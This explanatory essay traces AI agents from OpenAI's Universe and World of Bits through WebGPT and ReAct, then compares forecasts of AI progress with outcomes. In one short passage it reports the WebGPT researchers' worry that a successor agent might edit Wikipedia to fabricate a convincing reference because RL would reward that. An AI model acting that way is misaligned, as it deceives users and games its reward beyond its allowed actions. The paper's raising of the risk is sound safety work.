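OpenAI's *Universe* (2016) offered a thousand environments for training agents, including browser tasks and many simple online games. The agent received the pixels of a remote desktop and sent back key presses and mouse movements, so OpenAI could add almost any program without changing the program's code. For many games, a separate neural network read the score off the screen to provide the reward.

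The goal was a single agent that could apply its experience to unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI complained that agents of the time started from scratch and had to "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials". It hoped they would pick up knowledge of the world by practising many different tasks. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, wrote in *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI (Clark, 2016) that AI's new battleground was "environments and computation, rather than static datasets", but GPT-3 later got its knowledge of the world from a static dataset.

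One Universe agent learned the video game Pong in an hour and scored 17 on a scale from −21 to 21. People scored no better than −11 because the game ran so fast. Web pages were harder, and OpenAI built 80 miniature ones with tasks that ranged from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email program. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) added tasks on real websites. Crowdworkers wrote questions and recorded themselves finding the answers with mouse and keyboard, and the team stored copies of the sites so that every agent would face the same pages. Agents that imitated these recordings and then trained with RL completed a range of tasks, but the team concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large" (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI’s new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*).

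The main obstacle was that success was so rare. In the version of these tasks used by Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, the agent gets a reward of +1 at the end if it has done everything right and −1 otherwise. Suppose a task takes five correct clicks and each page has 20 elements to click on. An agent that clicks at random succeeds once in 20⁵, or 3.2 million, attempts. All its failures earn the same reward, so until it succeeds it can't learn which clicks were good. The number of attempts falls very quickly if the agent has some idea of where to click:

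| How the agent chooses each click | Average number of attempts per success |
|---|---|
| At random among 20 elements | 3,200,000 |
| At random among 4 plausible elements | 1,024 |
| Correctly half the time | 32 |
| Correctly 90% of the time | 1.7 |

Liu and colleagues used human demonstrations to narrow the choice of actions. From a recording of someone forwarding an email, their program derived a workflow: click an email title, click a "Forward" button, type an address into a text box, click "Send". The workflow doesn't specify which email to click, but it rules out most useless actions. With at most ten demonstrations per task, their agent did much better than the 2017 system, which had used about 200. On a simulated inbox it succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 43% for the same network trained by imitation and ordinary RL. On a page with 5 to 12 boxes to tick, it succeeded 84% of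 the time, compared with 0% for the network trained by imitation and RL. Neither version could reliably act on every matching post in a simulated social media feed, a task that took up to 12 steps.

*Learning to Navigate the Web* (2018) reports that agents trained without demonstrations achieved a 100% success rate on several difficult tasks from the World of Bits collection. Agents were therefore still improving, but on miniature web pages, and people wanted agents that could use the real web.

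### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

The agents that looked most advanced in 2019 played video games. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which made about 20,000 moves per game, each chosen from at least 8,000 possibilities. Random play would never beat a professional team, but the game had two advantages over web pages for training. OpenAI could give small rewards during a game, such as for collecting resources. The agent also played mostly against itself, so one side won even when both played badly.

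OpenAI Five trained for ten months with PPO, the algorithm later used for InstructGPT. Training used about 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, roughly a fifth of what GPT-3 later used, and amounted to 45,000 years of play, according to OpenAI (2019). In April 2019 it beat the Dota 2 world champions by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although opponents abandoned 3,140 of them. OpenAI had expected to need new algorithms and was surprised that greater scale was enough.

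The agent could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters. In a test with up to 25, its play with the added characters improved too slowly to reach professional level before the match. It received game data directly instead of looking at the screen, and its purchases followed fixed scripts. OpenAI also acknowledged that so much training can be impractical outside a simulation.

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II with fewer simplifications. It had to move a camera around the map as people do, and DeepMind limited how fast it could act. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls it the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport without restrictions on the game. AlphaStar had about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues considered it hopeless to discover new strategies by simple self-play, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent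 reinforcement learning*. They therefore first trained the network to predict human moves from recorded games, which was enough to beat 84% of ranked players. They then trained each agent by reinforcement learning for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPU chips, penalizing it for departing too far from the imitation-trained network. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of players.

OpenAI later trained InstructGPT in much the same way. DeepMind (January 2019) predicted that AlphaStar's network design would help with language modelling. Language models ended up helping agents far more than AlphaStar helped language models.

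### Retrieval, code and a text browser

Meanwhile, other researchers were connecting language models to outside information. In May 2020 Patrick Lewis and colleagues published retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model receives relevant passages from a collection of documents before it answers. In such systems, according to *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a network turns the question and each passage into vectors, then scores and weights whole passages the way attention does with tokens. Training can adjust the search and the answers together because it can calculate how a small change in the vectors would affect the result, which it can't do with an outside search engine such as Bing.

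In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (July 2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced Codex, OpenAI's model for writing software. They trained GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters on 159 GB of Python code, then tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems they had written, with an average of 7.7 software tests each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-3 solved none. When Codex made 100 attempts at each problem, at least one attempt passed the tests for 70.2% of the problems.

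The team estimated these figures from 200 attempts per problem. If c out of n attempts are correct, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one correct attempt is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 correct attempts out of 200, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is 41%.

A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the team used the tests to pick out a correct program, but only 44.5% when they chose the program with the highest average probability per token. The model often wrote a correct program that its own probabilities didn't identify, so automatic tests were very valuable. Codex still wrote each program in one go, with no feedback from running it.

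WebGPT, from December 2021, did see the results of its actions. It was a version of GPT-3 that could use a text-only web browser through these commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
| Click a link | Opens another page |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next occurrence of some text |
| Quote | Saves a passage as a reference |
| Scroll down, scroll up, top | Moves around the page |
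| Back | Returns to the previous page |
| End | Stops browsing, either to answer or to skip the question |

At each step the model read a summary that contained the question, the visible part of the page and some other information, and then wrote one command. The software carried it out and produced a new summary, which was the model's only memory of its earlier steps. After at most 100 actions, the model received its saved quotes and wrote an answer with references. Nakano and colleagues trained it as follows:

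1. People answered about 6,000 questions with the same browser, nearly all from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and GPT-3 learned to imitate their commands.
2. Labellers compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, most of which went into training a reward model.
3. Some versions then trained with PPO to earn a higher score from the reward model.
4. The best version skipped the third stage. It wrote 64 answers to each question, and the reward model picked one.

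Labellers preferred this version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The best earlier system had scored 23% against the Reddit answers. Choosing among 64 answers helped more than RL did. Labellers preferred the chosen answers to those of the model trained only by imitation 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the RL version's answers.

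WebGPT could still repeat false claims. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, but one of its answers to another question was that the power of thought can make a wish come true. The team also worried that a more capable successor that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a convincing reference, and that RL would reward it for doing so. They considered this risk very low for WebGPT, which could only search and follow links.

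### Reasoning and acting in one loop

WebGPT needed thousands of demonstrations, partly because GPT-3 had not learned the browser's commands. Ten months later, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) got a similar loop to work with one to six examples in the prompt of Google's PaLM. It also let the model write down its reasoning between actions. The paper expands the set of possible actions A to A ∪ L, where L is everything the model could write. A written thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it is added to the model's input for the next action.

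Suppose the question is which of two magazines is older. The model writes that it needs both founding dates and searches Wikipedia for the first magazine. The software returns the first five sentences of the article, and the model writes down the year 1844. It does the same for the second magazine, finds 1989, and compares the two years before answering.

The team tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require information from at least two Wikipedia articles, and on FEVER, which asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim:

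| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning only | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Actions only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Best combination of ReAct and reasoning only | 35.1% | 64.6% |
| Best system trained for the task | 67.5% | 89.5% |

ReAct, which adds reasoning to actions, scored only about two points higher than actions alone, but it had a larger effect on the kinds of errors. In a sample of wrong answers on HotpotQA, made-up facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none with ReAct. However, ReAct made more logical errors and often repeated the same steps without making progress.

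ReAct's results were more impressive on interactive tasks. It beat systems trained on between 1,000 and 100,000 examples by 34 percentage points in ALFWorld, a text game, and by 10 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) argues that alternating thought and action did not cause these gains. In its experiments on tasks such as ALFWorld, success depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the task, and even replacing words with synonyms could hurt performance.

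This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting technique, but it matters less for later agents, whose developers train them to work in such a loop. Yao and colleagues had already taken a step in this direction by fine-tuning smaller models on 3,000 of ReAct's successful attempts. On HotpotQA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat every prompting method they tried on a 62-billion-parameter model.

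By early 2026, METR's time horizon for software tasks had reached about 12 hours, but none of the models in Hong's test later that year met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### Were agents tried too early?

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy said the World of Bits project had been "so early that we shouldn't have been working on that". Rewards were so rare that an agent pressing keys at random could use any amount of compute and learn nothing. He thought the agent first needed the representations that a language model acquires in pretraining. He also called the field's years of RL on games a misstep, and said he had always doubted that games would lead to an AI that could do work such as accounting.

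Shunyu Yao, the first author of ReAct, makes a similar argument in the essay *The Second Half*. Reinforcement learning needs an algorithm, an environment and prior knowledge. Researchers had concentrated on algorithms, and OpenAI then added environments, but hardly anyone worked on prior knowledge. It turned out to matter most, and it came from language pretraining. In the clicking example, a model that picks the right element half the time needs 32 attempts per success instead of 3.2 million, and reinforcement learning can improve it from there.

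Yao's own experience suggests that pretraining alone was not enough. In 2019 Yao trained GPT-2 to play text adventures, but it needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and did not get better at new ones. Yao concluded that agents also had to reason in words before they acted. For programming, at least, the prior knowledge could come from code itself. Chen and colleagues found that starting Codex from GPT-3 sped up training but did not improve the final model, possibly because they had so much code to train on.

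Yet OpenAI returned to its early project once it had better models. The Decoder reports that the computer-use part of ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, was code-named "World of Bits 2". Its developers again let a model experiment with tools and rewarded it for results, this time across hundreds of thousands of virtual machines and with perhaps 100,000 times as much compute. They said the model had to be able to complete basic tasks before RL could begin. The 2017 project also influenced later research. Liu and colleagues expanded its miniature web pages into a larger benchmark, and one of WebShop's creators named it as a core inspiration in a 2022 blog post, also called *World of Bits*.

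Karpathy is probably right that World of Bits could not have produced a useful agent in 2017, however much compute OpenAI had used. The work may still have been worthwhile, since building test environments cost much less than training OpenAI Five. But somebody could have built similar environments in 2021, so the early start may have saved little time.

OpenAI wrote in December 2016 that agents could one day look things up online, manage email and calendars, and use a terminal, all of which they now do. It was also right that agents needed knowledge of the world, but wrong to expect them to get it by practising games and other tasks. A forecaster impressed by OpenAI Five in 2019 would have made the same mistake, and as late as 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo still expected games to play a large part in training agents. WebGPT was better evidence of the method, because it combined pretraining, imitation,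 human preferences and a browser in one system.

OpenAI compared Universe to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which the error rate had fallen from 28% to 3% in six years. It gave no date for capable computer-use agents, but progress at that pace would have produced them by about 2022. ChatGPT agent came out in 2025, and OpenAI still advised against using it for critical tasks.

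## What surveys, tournaments and forecasting models predicted

OpenAI gave no probabilities or dates when it described its hopes for computer-use agents in 2016, and most researchers writing about their own work gave none either. But between 2016 and 2022 several groups collected numerical forecasts. Most of the forecasters expected progress in mathematics and language to be slower than it was. People who made predictions about driving and medicine in the same years often expected progress to be faster than it was. Hardly any of the forecasting questions were about which techniques would bring the progress.

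### Machine-learning researchers in 2016

In May and June 2016, a year before the transformer, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They contacted 1,634 people and 352 replied. Each respondent estimated when some of 32 milestones would become feasible, and the team combined the answers into a date by which each milestone had a 50% chance:

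| Milestone | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee | Early 2022 | Not achieved by then |
| Translate most text as well as a fluent speaker with no training in translation | Mid-2024 | Roughly on time |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms such as quicksort | Mid-2024 | Codex, July 2021 |
| Write a school history essay that would get a high grade | Early 2026 | ChatGPT and GPT-4, 2022–2023 |
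| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | Early 2050 | A DeepSeek model, November 2025 |
| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which to prove | Late 2059 | Partly, 2026 |

Nobody ran most of these tests exactly as worded, so the last column partly reflects judgement. The language and coding forecasts were off by about three years at most, but the mathematics forecasts were off by decades. DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. The theorem milestone is harder to judge. The Riemann hypothesis is far more difficult than the theorems journals usually publish, but a mathematician worked with Claude on the proof, and Claude did not come up with the conjecture.

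The same survey is better known for its forecast of when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer gave this a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. Other respondents answered a nearly equivalent question, about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined answer was 122 years. The two answers differ by 77 years, so the respondents probably didn't have firm views about dates that far away, and their forecasts for narrower milestones deserve more weight.

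### Forecasts that were too fast

Self-driving cars also fell short of predictions. In October 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, but took years to expand to other cities. The researchers in Grace's survey expected AI to be able to drive trucks by 2027, and in late 2026 people still drive nearly all of them.

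Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said in 2016 that people "should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. Hinton told the New York Times that year that he had meant only reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, are a better sample of careful forecasting than the predictions of Musk, who was selling cars, or Hinton, who was making a point to an audience. A 2023 analysis of Metaculus's record, published by Open Philanthropy, cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions. The review found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters were biased towards expecting faster progress than occurred. A reader in mid-2021 therefore had no good reason to think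 forecasters generally underestimated AI progress.

These errors have something in common. A car has to handle rare situations safely, and a radiologist also talks to doctors and takes responsibility for the diagnosis. In mathematics and programming, by contrast, a model can fail many times without serious consequences, and a computer can often check the result.

### Cotra's estimate from the human brain

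In 2020 Ajeya Cotra published a long report, usually called Bio Anchors, that tried to calculate when AI would transform the world economy. It compared two quantities. One was the compute needed to train such a system, which Cotra estimated from several biological comparisons, chiefly the computing power of the human brain. The other was the effective compute that developers would have each year:

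effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Cotra's median date was around 2050. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reviewed the report using John Crox's 2025 comparison of its forecasts with real data. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, and so more or less predicted the wave of data-centre construction. She did not account for training runs getting longer. Her large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which measures how much less compute a developer needs for the same result because methods have improved. She expected it to grow by 30% a year, but it grew by about 200%.

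The effect is easy to see with constant growth rates, a simplification of what Cotra assumed. Alexander puts the distance to be covered at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Cotra's forecast implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, and the actual figure was 10.7:

| What one corrects | Growth in actual compute | Growth in efficiency | Combined growth | Years to a factor of a trillion |
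|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Compute only | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 18 |
| Efficiency only | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.4× | 13 |
| Both | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

Cotra took the efficiency estimate mainly from one paper on image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew 68% a year. Cotra then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers improve fastest on narrow tests they can optimize directly. The reasoning was plausible, but the adjustment moved the estimate further from the truth. Later research found that measured efficiency grows much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM fits this finding, since it was modest in small models and grew with scale.

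Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist soon cited this as a reason for distrust, though he thought the result depended mainly on Moore's law. Two years later, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn predicted that algorithms would improve faster than the report assumed. He also objected that the model was overconfident because it used single values for quantities that should have been ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

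Alexander reports that a later version of the model gives 2030 when Crox enters the corrected growth rates. He counts this in Cotra's favour because it matches current opinion, but this compares one forecast with others, since the predicted event has not happened. The growth rates have been measured, and Cotra was right about those for spending and hardware, which had the most doubters.

### The MATH contest

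In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best accuracy any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of each of the next four years, and the prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark. Steinhardt (2022) scored the first round in *AI forecasting one year in*.

The most striking result was on MATH, a collection of problems from mathematics contests. The best system scored 6.9% when the forecasting contest opened. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU, the set of exam questions, they expected 57.1% and the actual score was 68%. The forecasters had considered scores this high very unlikely on both tests. Progress on a video-recognition test was also somewhat faster than expected. It was slower than expected only on images altered to fool the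 classifier.

The MATH record came from Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on mathematical text. It wrote out its steps and took the most common answer among many attempts. Google happened to publish it on the day the forecasts closed, and the score depended heavily on that coincidence. But the miss owed little to the timing or to Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a forecast could be. Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record that used software without this limit. Samotsvety's forecast was for 2026, and even for that year Minerva's 50.3% was around the 75th percentile.

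Steinhardt also expected too little progress. He was surprised in 2021 that the forecasters predicted more than 50% on MATH by 2025, and somebody had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. A commenter on *AI forecasting one year in* suggested looking at how scores had risen on earlier benchmarks. On LAMBADA, for instance, accuracy had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. The commenter admitted thinking of this only afterwards, but the information was available in 2021. It was also known by then that models did better at arithmetic when they wrote out steps, which the published MATH score of 6.9% didn't reflect.

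Some forecasters did learn from the miss. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared forecasts made in 2022 for June 2023 with the actual results. The MATH record was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his own forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. Metaculus did slightly better than he did, but Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again.

### The persuasion tournament and the mathematical olympiad

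The largest of these exercises was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists made predictions and tried to change each other's minds. Of its 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups had given these probabilities to what actually happened in AI:

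| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same improvement in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so they count as closer to one large forecasting error than to four independent ones. The specialists did better than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

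Individual forecasters also failed to beat a formula that extended the existing trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities. Some of their worst errors were about the inputs to AI. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* lists the tournament's forecasts beside estimates from Epoch AI. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6% to 11% a year, whereas Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. They expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by 23% to 58% a year. Cotra had made the same error about algorithms, but not the one about spending.

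A few months earlier, in November 2021, two well-known writers on AI risk had compared their probabilities that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold under the contest's time limits between 2022 and 2025. Paul Christiano, who had led the work on learning from human preferences, put the chance below 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano (2022) recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Some readers gave higher probabilities, and one set up a play-money market where traders put the chance between 40% and 58% soon after it opened.

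In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Christiano conceded. He had worked out in advance how much credit each outcome should earn. Yudkowsky had given gold a probability of 16%, twice Christiano's 8%, so he gained one bit (log₂ 2). If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% for that outcome was not much higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. This is a sensible way to keep score, though Yudkowsky had also thought gold unlikely.

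Christiano had called his estimate an intuition about a field he had never worked in, with almost no trend to extrapolate. He also set a rule for identifying the contest's hardest problem and gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve it. Under that rule, the hardest problem in 2025 was the sixth, which neither of the systems that reached gold that year solved.

### Questions about methods

Nearly all of these questions asked for a score or a date. A forecaster who predicted 50% on MATH got the same credit whether they expected the system to use chain of thought, tree search or a calculator. When the wording did suggest a method, it was often the wrong one. The 2016 survey described a system that wrote quicksort from a definition of a sorted list and a few examples of sorting, but Codex could write such code because it was trained on a great deal of Python. Readers of the olympiad bet discussed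 geometry solvers and standard tricks for inequalities, but the winning systems of 2025 were general reasoning models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

The main exception is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of language researchers conducted in May and June 2022, shortly before Minerva appeared. It reports the answers of 327 people who had each co-authored at least two recent papers in the field, about 5% of those who qualified. Only 17% agreed that existing techniques, scaled up with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in language processing. Respondents had guessed that 47% would agree, the survey's largest gap between actual and guessed agreement.

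Half of the respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax, would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of strong assumptions built in by experts. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would draw on specific results from recent linguistics or cognitive science. Michael and colleagues found this surprising because the leading systems of 2022 drew on almost no such results. The largest group expected the most influential advances of the next decade to come from better formulation of problems and tasks rather than from more hardware and data.

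The percentages are rough because most respondents came from universities, more than half were in the United States, and many had found the survey through Twitter. The statement about scaling also remains unsettled, as it covers the whole century. In the majority's defense, reasoning models needed reinforcement learning on top of larger pretraining runs. But reinforcement learning is also a general method that uses a lot of compute, and developers have not needed the linguistic structure that half the respondents thought necessary. The survey is also a useful check on hindsight, because it shows that most respondents did not believe in scaling in 2022 and overestimated how many of their colleagues did.

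Steinhardt went further than the survey and gave reasons for his 2022 forecasts. Reviewing them a year later, he found that he had named most of the sources of improvement on MATH, including larger models and better chains of thought, but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. The 69.6% result came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on correct solutions written by a model. OpenAI did this only to make the format of the steps uniform, but Steinhardt guessed that it had also added about eight percentage points. The fine-tuning was in effect one round of the STaR method, sixteen months before o1, though a forecaster could not have learned this from the score alone.

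### Expectations in 2026

Forecasts in the large expert surveys barely changed between 2016 and 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which experts gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060, about the same as in 2016. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), an overview from the research organization RAND, reports that the median was still 2060 in the 2022 survey and fell to 2047 in 2023. The median therefore barely changed after the transformer, GPT-3 and chain-of-thought prompting, but fell by 13 years in the year ChatGPT became famous. The 2023 survey was still the most recent large one when RAND wrote in early 2026, although its respondents answered before the first reasoning models came out.

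Forecasters who follow the field closely tend to give earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues put the central estimates of prediction markets and compute-based models in the 2030s. In spring 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group considers this milestone reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

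Some short-range forecasts have been accurate or have overestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most of the benchmark forecasts in a public survey were close to that year's results. Cotra took part, and wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her benchmark forecasts had been somewhat too high and her forecast of AI companies' revenue much too low. Her forecasts for 2026 then underestimated progress, including outside software. In January she had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer she thought this prediction had clearly failed, but when she looked more closely for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, she found the case more ambiguous.

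## What individual researchers and writers predicted

Participants in surveys and tournaments mostly predicted scores and dates. People who wrote their own forecasts could also explain which techniques would lead to progress and why. In the summer of 2021, two of them drew nearly opposite conclusions from GPT-3. Daniel Kokotajlo expected chatbots, then models that reason in writing, then AI assistants by 2026. The blogger Nostalgebraist expected larger language models to be useful but dull, and weak at abstract reasoning.

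### Kokotajlo's story of five years

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT. He wrote the most plausible account of 2022 that he could, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 from there, and continued this way to 2026. A story built this way will almost certainly go wrong somewhere. If each year's account has a 70% chance of being broadly right given the years before it, the chance that all five are right is only 17%. Kokotajlo knew this and did not claim to be confident in the story. He told Collier, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), that writing out a future in detail shows whether it is coherent, and that a step that sounded crazy sometimes turns out to follow naturally from the one before.

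Kokotajlo reasoned that since GPT-3 could predict text, the next step was to train models to produce useful text, which would give chatbots. A chatbot could then write a lot of text on the way to an answer and search the web as it went. He called this text "notes to self", and it is essentially chain of thought. Next, several models would work together in what he called "bureaucracies", with one calling another and a third reviewing the result. For 2025, he predicted that bigger models would no longer be exciting and that the new thing would be "making them run longer in bureaucracies of various designs before giving answers". OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024.

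Some of his numbers were also close. He expected the largest training run by 2024 to take about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and one estimate for Grok-2, a 2024 model from xAI, is 3 × 10²⁵. He expected AI revenue in 2023 to pay back training costs within about a year, and by the end of that year OpenAI was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $2 billion a year.

The techniques were already in use by August 2021. GPT-3's users had been getting it to work in steps for a year, and Zach Robertson had split an arithmetic problem between copies of the model, a simple example of a bureaucracy. Kokotajlo added the claim that such techniques would become a main direction of progress, and he gave a year for each stage.

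### Grading a story

In 2025 a reader picked out 35 predictions about the years 2022 to 2024 and graded them:

| Year | Predictions | Right | Wrong | Partly right or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| All | 35 | 19 | 7 | 9 |

(The last row is the sum of the yearly figures. The grader's own totals, which include 8 partly right and 6 wrong, do not add up to 35.) The share that was fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when each year builds on the last. The grader also rated how hard each prediction was, and every wrong one went beyond what experts agreed on at the time. Predictions about technology did better than those about society.

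The grader spent about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. The grader thought one of the best predictions was that no substantially bigger models would appear in 2024, but Collier counts it as partly a miss because developers did train some. The grader thought one of the worst was that the hype would fade that year, but another reader found it exactly right. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, similarly complains about Kokotajlo's next scenario, *AI 2027*, that a forecaster cannot count how many details of a story came true or measure how close they were.

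Scott Alexander, who helped write that next scenario, judged the 2021 essay more generously. In *Introducing AI 2027* he wrote of it, "He got it all right", and then listed exceptions. The essay predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. The essay also predicted that an AI would play the negotiation game Diplomacy well in 2025, but one did in 2022.

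Kokotajlo's own review, in the interview with Collier, concentrates on three larger misses:

- **Games.** He expected developers to make agents by training language models on many games, Diplomacy among them. They used mathematics, programming and web research instead. He had not considered that a model must process a huge number of image tokens to play a video game, or that a chatbot that plays Minecraft would earn little extra money.
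- **Propaganda.** He expected AI-driven persuasion and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological camps, each with its own technology, by 2026. He now says he basically missed this one, though he also thinks nobody can measure well how much AI propaganda there is.
- **Chip factories.** He expected many new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024. Seven opened between 2022 and 2024, of which three could make chips relevant to AI and none could make the most advanced ones.

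He also underestimated some developments. For example, he expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, but the number has passed a billion.

### The case for scale

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had made a much more general prediction two years earlier. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods which can use ever more computation end up beating methods that build in human knowledge. In 1997, a chess program beat the world champion by massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same pattern appeared in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton wrote that built-in knowledge helps at first but eventually holds back progress. He named search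 and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

Sutton's argument was a good forecast of the kind of method that would win. Three years later, half of the language researchers in one survey still thought explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, but the leading systems have done without it. However, Sutton gave no dates, and his argument did not favour one scalable method over another, so a reader in 2019 could have cited it equally well in support of OpenAI Five or GPT-2.

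Language models also confirm Sutton's argument only imperfectly. He wanted agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A pretrained model contains a great deal of what people have discovered, although it learned this from text rather than from programmers. Patel says in *Dario Amodei* (2026) that Sutton remains sceptical of language models. In Patel's paraphrase, Sutton objects that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom-made training environments to learn to use a spreadsheet.

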